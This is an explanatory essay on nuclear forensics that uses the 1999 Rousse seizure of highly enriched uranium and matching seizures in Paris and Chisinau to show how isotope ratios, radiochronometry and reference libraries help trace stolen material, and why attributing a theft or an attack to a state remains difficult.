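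A rough calculation gives nearly the same figures. Of 100 original atoms, 90 are uranium-235, and the reactor uses up 45 of these. About one in six of those 45 becomes uranium-236, which makes 7.5, and the rest split. The remaining 45 uranium-235 atoms, the 7.5 uranium-236 atoms and the other 10 original atoms add up to 62.5 atoms of uranium, of which 72% are uranium-235 and 12% are uranium-236.

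This excludes used fuel from ordinary power stations, which usually starts below 5% uranium-235, and bomb material that has never been in a reactor. The type of reactor was less certain. Niemeyer and Hutcheon preferred a research reactor but had difficulty matching both the uranium and the plutonium in one computer model. Their model also assumed a particular fuel shape, and they did not know the real one.

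The wax, paper and lead suggested that somebody had assembled the package in Eastern Europe from local materials. This is good evidence about the packer but weaker evidence about the uranium, because a smuggler could have repackaged the powder hundreds of kilometres from the plant. The ampoule provides some evidence of the uranium's source. The Center for Public Integrity quotes a 2014 textbook, co-written by one of the Livermore investigators, as saying that the ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples from particular production runs. If the powder was still in its original ampoule, it had probably come from a plant's retained samples.

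### Dating the uranium

The laboratory also worked out when the uranium was last purified. Natural and enriched uranium both contain a little uranium-234, which slowly decays into thorium-230. Purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate.

The half-life of uranium-234 is about 245,000 years, so the fraction that decays each year is

λ = ln 2 ÷ half-life = 0.693 ÷ 245,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁶

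Thorium-230 also decays, at its own rate λ₂ (its half-life is about 75,000 years). If purification removed all the thorium, the ratio of thorium-230 atoms to uranium-234 atoms after t years is

R = λ ÷ (λ₂ − λ) × (1 − e^(−(λ₂ − λ)t))

Over a few decades, hardly any of the new thorium has time to decay, and the formula reduces to

R ≈ λt, or t ≈ R ÷ λ

A ratio of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 28 thorium atoms per million uranium-234 atoms, therefore means about ten years have passed. The simplification causes an error of about three hours over that time.

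Incomplete purification is a more serious source of error. If the plant leaves some thorium behind, the sample appears older than it is. One leftover thorium atom for every 3.6 million atoms of uranium-234 would add about 36 days.

To check for this, the laboratory used seven such clocks, each with a different pair of parent and daughter isotopes. In another pair, uranium-235 decays into protactinium-231. Thorium, protactinium and americium behave differently in a chemical plant, so a poor purification would probably make the clocks give different dates. The clocks based on americium and actinium did give slightly older dates, which Niemeyer and Hutcheon thought was consistent with Purex, the standard process for recovering uranium and plutonium from used fuel. The other clocks gave an average date of 30 October 1993, with an uncertainty of 25 days. Smith gives the uncertainty as 50 days,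 perhaps because the two figures use different confidence levels.

Faking this date would be much harder than changing a file's timestamp. To make the uranium look ten years older, a forger could add thorium-230, but would also have to add about one atom of protactinium-231 for every 100 million atoms of uranium-235, along with the right amounts of the other decay products. These isotopes are scarce, and a mistake with any of them would make the clocks give different dates.

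A smuggler with a chemical laboratory could make the uranium look younger by purifying it again, which removes the daughters. The new date would then be the true date of the smuggler's own work. Purifying the uranium again might also remove some of the impurities that link a sample to a plant, but it would not change the uranium's isotopic composition.

The date gives only a rough idea of when the theft happened. If the plant carried out the last purification, someone stole the uranium between late 1993 and May 1999.

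### Matching samples in Paris and Chisinau

Police later seized very similar uranium in Paris and in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova. Smith compares the three cases and gives 72.2% uranium-235 for Rousse, slightly less than Niemeyer and Hutcheon reported. The table uses their isotope figures for Rousse and Smith's for the other two seizures:

| Seizure | Amount | Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 | Last purification |
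|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rousse, May 1999 | about 4 g | 72.7% | 12.1% | October 1993, ± 25 or 50 days |
| Paris, July 2001 | about 0.5 g | 72.6% | 12.2% | November 1994, ± 100 days |
| Chisinau, June 2011 | 4.4 g | 72.7% | 12.1% | December 1992, ± 1 year |

The three samples very likely have a common source, because they share a mix of isotopes that few reactors would produce and each came in a glass ampoule inside yellow wax and a lead container. The dates of the Rousse and Paris samples are about a year apart, which is more than the stated errors can explain. This suggests that the two samples came from different batches, unless one of the laboratories underestimated its error.

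In 2015, five current or former US officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the intelligence agencies had reached a consensus on the case. They feared that thieves had taken enough uranium for a bomb and were showing buyers samples. The sellers in all three cases claimed to have more.

The matching samples are weak evidence for this larger stock. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told the Center that a thief could sweep hundreds of ampoules from a shelf into a suitcase. Such a thief could offer buyers identical samples for years without having any more to sell. A real stock would also produce matching samples, so the matches hardly help to distinguish it from a theft of samples. The ampoule slightly favours the theft, though the officials may have had other evidence they could not share.

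### Why the source remained uncertain

By May 2002 GAO considered it "probable" that the Rousse uranium came from Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the Urals. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity in 2015 that they believed all three samples came from Mayak. In 2021 Smith still called the exact source inconclusive and ruled out only a North American origin.

The published dates give only an upper limit on how long the laboratory work took. The American study began in 2000, and Livermore presented its results in October 2002, so the work took less than three years. The presentation came 41 months after the seizure. These dates are weak evidence of how fast the laboratory could have worked, because no decision about going to war depended on the results.

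Measurements can show what is distinctive about a sample, but investigators need something from a plant for comparison before they can name it as the source. Niemeyer and Hutcheon suggested that a facility's records might be enough. If a regulator knew which plants had been reprocessing fuel of this kind in October 1993, the date and the isotopes might identify one of them, or at least eliminate many. But if the plant was Mayak, Russia held those records. According to the Center, Russia refused to provide the necessary information or even admit that any material was missing.

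### Reference libraries and their gaps

A reference library lets investigators make some of these comparisons without asking the suspect. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007) described building one with samples and manufacturing data from major American fuel suppliers. In 2006 the laboratory also signed agreements with Kazakhstan's state nuclear company, KazAtomProm, and with officials in Tajikistan.

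These partners could supply uranium ore and civilian fuel, but these were little help with reprocessed, highly enriched uranium from a restricted Russian site. Livermore had a separate, classified library for such material. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it contained radioactive particles that officials and intelligence sources had collected around the world. Outsiders cannot tell whether it includes anything from the right building at Mayak.

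*Nuclear Forensics* (2008), a report by a working group of two scientific bodies, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the American Physical Society, distinguishes databases of past measurements from archives of physical samples. Both were incomplete at the time. An archive is more useful when a new case depends on a property that nobody has measured before, because analysts can re-examine the old samples with better instruments.

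An incomplete library is more useful for ruling out sources than for identifying one. If a seized sample differs from everything a plant is known to have made, investigators can probably rule out that plant. If it matches a plant in the library, another plant that used the same process but never supplied a sample might match equally well. Model fingerprints, the nearest AI counterpart, also depend on known samples.

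Smith recommends that each country keep a national library of its own materials and check seized material against it. This lets a country help without giving away samples that might reveal how it makes weapons material. But the country with the most to hide would also be checking its own library, and could falsely report that it had found no match.

### What laboratories can do in two months

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG), an informal association of scientists, police and regulators, regularly tests how well laboratories can analyse an unknown sample. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) helps run these exercises and describes the eighth, which ended in May 2026. Twenty-seven laboratories received four materials containing uranium from two fictional crime scenes, and had to submit reports after 24 hours, one week and two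 months.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What happened when a mock nuclear security crime met its match* (2026) describes one participant's experience. In the scenario, a celebrity had received a threatening note and radioactive material. The team delivered its first report, based on microscopy and gamma radiation measurements, within 24 hours. It finished the full analysis, including tests that destroy part of the sample, within two months.

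PNNL's account of the eighth exercise does not include the laboratories' measurements, but more is public about the fourth. PNNL (2017) reports that laboratories from 16 countries or organisations studied three samples of low-enriched uranium in that exercise. Ten laboratories tried to date the samples and produced 12 results using three pairs of isotopes. The vast majority of the results agreed with one another and with the known history of the material. This is good evidence that the dating method works when different laboratories use it, at least on low-enriched uranium oxide.

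The exercise was less realistic as a test of finding the source, because participants could compare the samples with data on the products of three invented plants. Investigators at Rousse had no such data, and the source remained uncertain more for that reason than because of any shortage of good instruments.

### After a nuclear explosion

An explosion destroys the packaging and mixes the material with melted soil and building rubble, but it also produces new evidence. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear weapon. Within days, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific. On 23 September, President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union.

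The Americans had to find out whether there had been an explosion and what kind it was. They hardly needed to ask whose bomb it was, because no other country was likely to be testing one there. After an attack on a city, everyone would know about the explosion, and the difficulty would be tracing it to a source. The American Physical Society and AAAS stress that this makes reference samples far more important than they were during the Cold War. They estimated how long each answer would take:

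| Question | Time after the explosion |
|---|---|
| Was radioactivity involved? | an hour or less |
| Was it a nuclear explosion? | an hour or less |
| Did the bomb use uranium or plutonium? | hours to days |
| How old was the material, and how did somebody produce it? | a week to months |
| What was the design of the bomb? | weeks to months |

The early answers would still leave many countries as possible sources. The group counted more than 40 countries with enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon. If the material were plutonium, the list would shrink to 13, of which seven had exploded a plutonium bomb and six others had enough plutonium from power reactors. Even these lists would show only where the material could have come from, since a thief can take it to a country that has none.

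The laboratory can start only when it has debris. A sample needs to contain only about a billionth of the bomb's fission products, but the crater would be too radioactive to enter for some time. Different elements condense at different moments as the fireball cools, so teams would need samples from several places, including the drifting cloud, to reconstruct the original mixture. They would then compare the debris with computer models of possible bomb designs and repeat the measurements where the two disagreed.

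The working group warned that a staff shortage could lengthen these times further. It counted 35 to 50 scientists working in nuclear forensics at the US national laboratories and thought an emergency would require two or three times as many. These figures are from 2008, and the workforce and instruments may have improved since then. The 2026 exercise suggests that two months is still a reasonable allowance for a full analysis of intact material, which is easier to study than debris.

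The group recommended a standing panel of experts to tell leaders what the analysts knew, how confident they were and where agencies disagreed. The group thought that without this panel, pressure for a quick answer might lead a government to accuse the wrong country, by mistake or because the accusation was convenient.

### Theft, transfer and orders

Suppose the debris from a bomb matches uranium from Mayak. A worker might have stolen the uranium, a corrupt manager might have sold it, or the Russian government might have given it to the attackers and told them what to destroy. The isotopes, impurities and date of purification could be identical in all three cases, so the match is almost no evidence that the government ordered the attack (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that nuclear forensics will always be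 limited by the information in the material itself.

A few laboratory findings would still help answer the question. If the uranium was last purified in 2025, it could not have come straight from a theft in the 1990s. If the weapon's design matched one of Russia's own, a thief who had stolen only powder would be an unlikely culprit. Neither finding would prove that the Russian government gave an order, because somebody could have stolen the material recently or taken a complete weapon. The American Physical Society and AAAS consider the theft of an intact weapon less likely than the theft of material.

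In the three smuggling cases, nearly everything investigators learned about the people involved came from ordinary police work. The Rousse driver had a receipt and told officers about his route. In Chisinau, the supposed buyer was working with the police, who were monitoring the sellers' calls and emails. The Center for Public Integrity counted seven people prosecuted across the three cases, all considered low-level. Moldova named a former Russian colonel as the leader of the Chisinau group, but Russia did not answer its requests for information about him. Nobody has publicly identified the original thief.

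The amounts and the sellers' behaviour make a Russian government operation unlikely. A state that wanted to arm a terrorist group would have little reason to send a few grams at a time through smugglers who did not know their buyers. This argument would be much weaker after an explosion, when investigators might know nothing about how the material had travelled.

One way around the problem is to hold states responsible for their fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) whether or not they ordered an attack. The Arms Control Association has published an argument for an international norm of this kind. Under such a norm, a reliable match to a plant would be enough to establish some responsibility, and governments would have a strong incentive to guard their stocks.

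But the norm could also make matches harder to obtain. A government that expected to be blamed for uranium stolen in 1993 would have less reason to report the loss, open its production records or contribute samples to a library. The norm would probably work better if it were much more lenient toward states that reported a theft promptly than toward those that concealed one. Investigators would then have to find out when the government learned that the material was missing, which they could not determine from the uranium itself.
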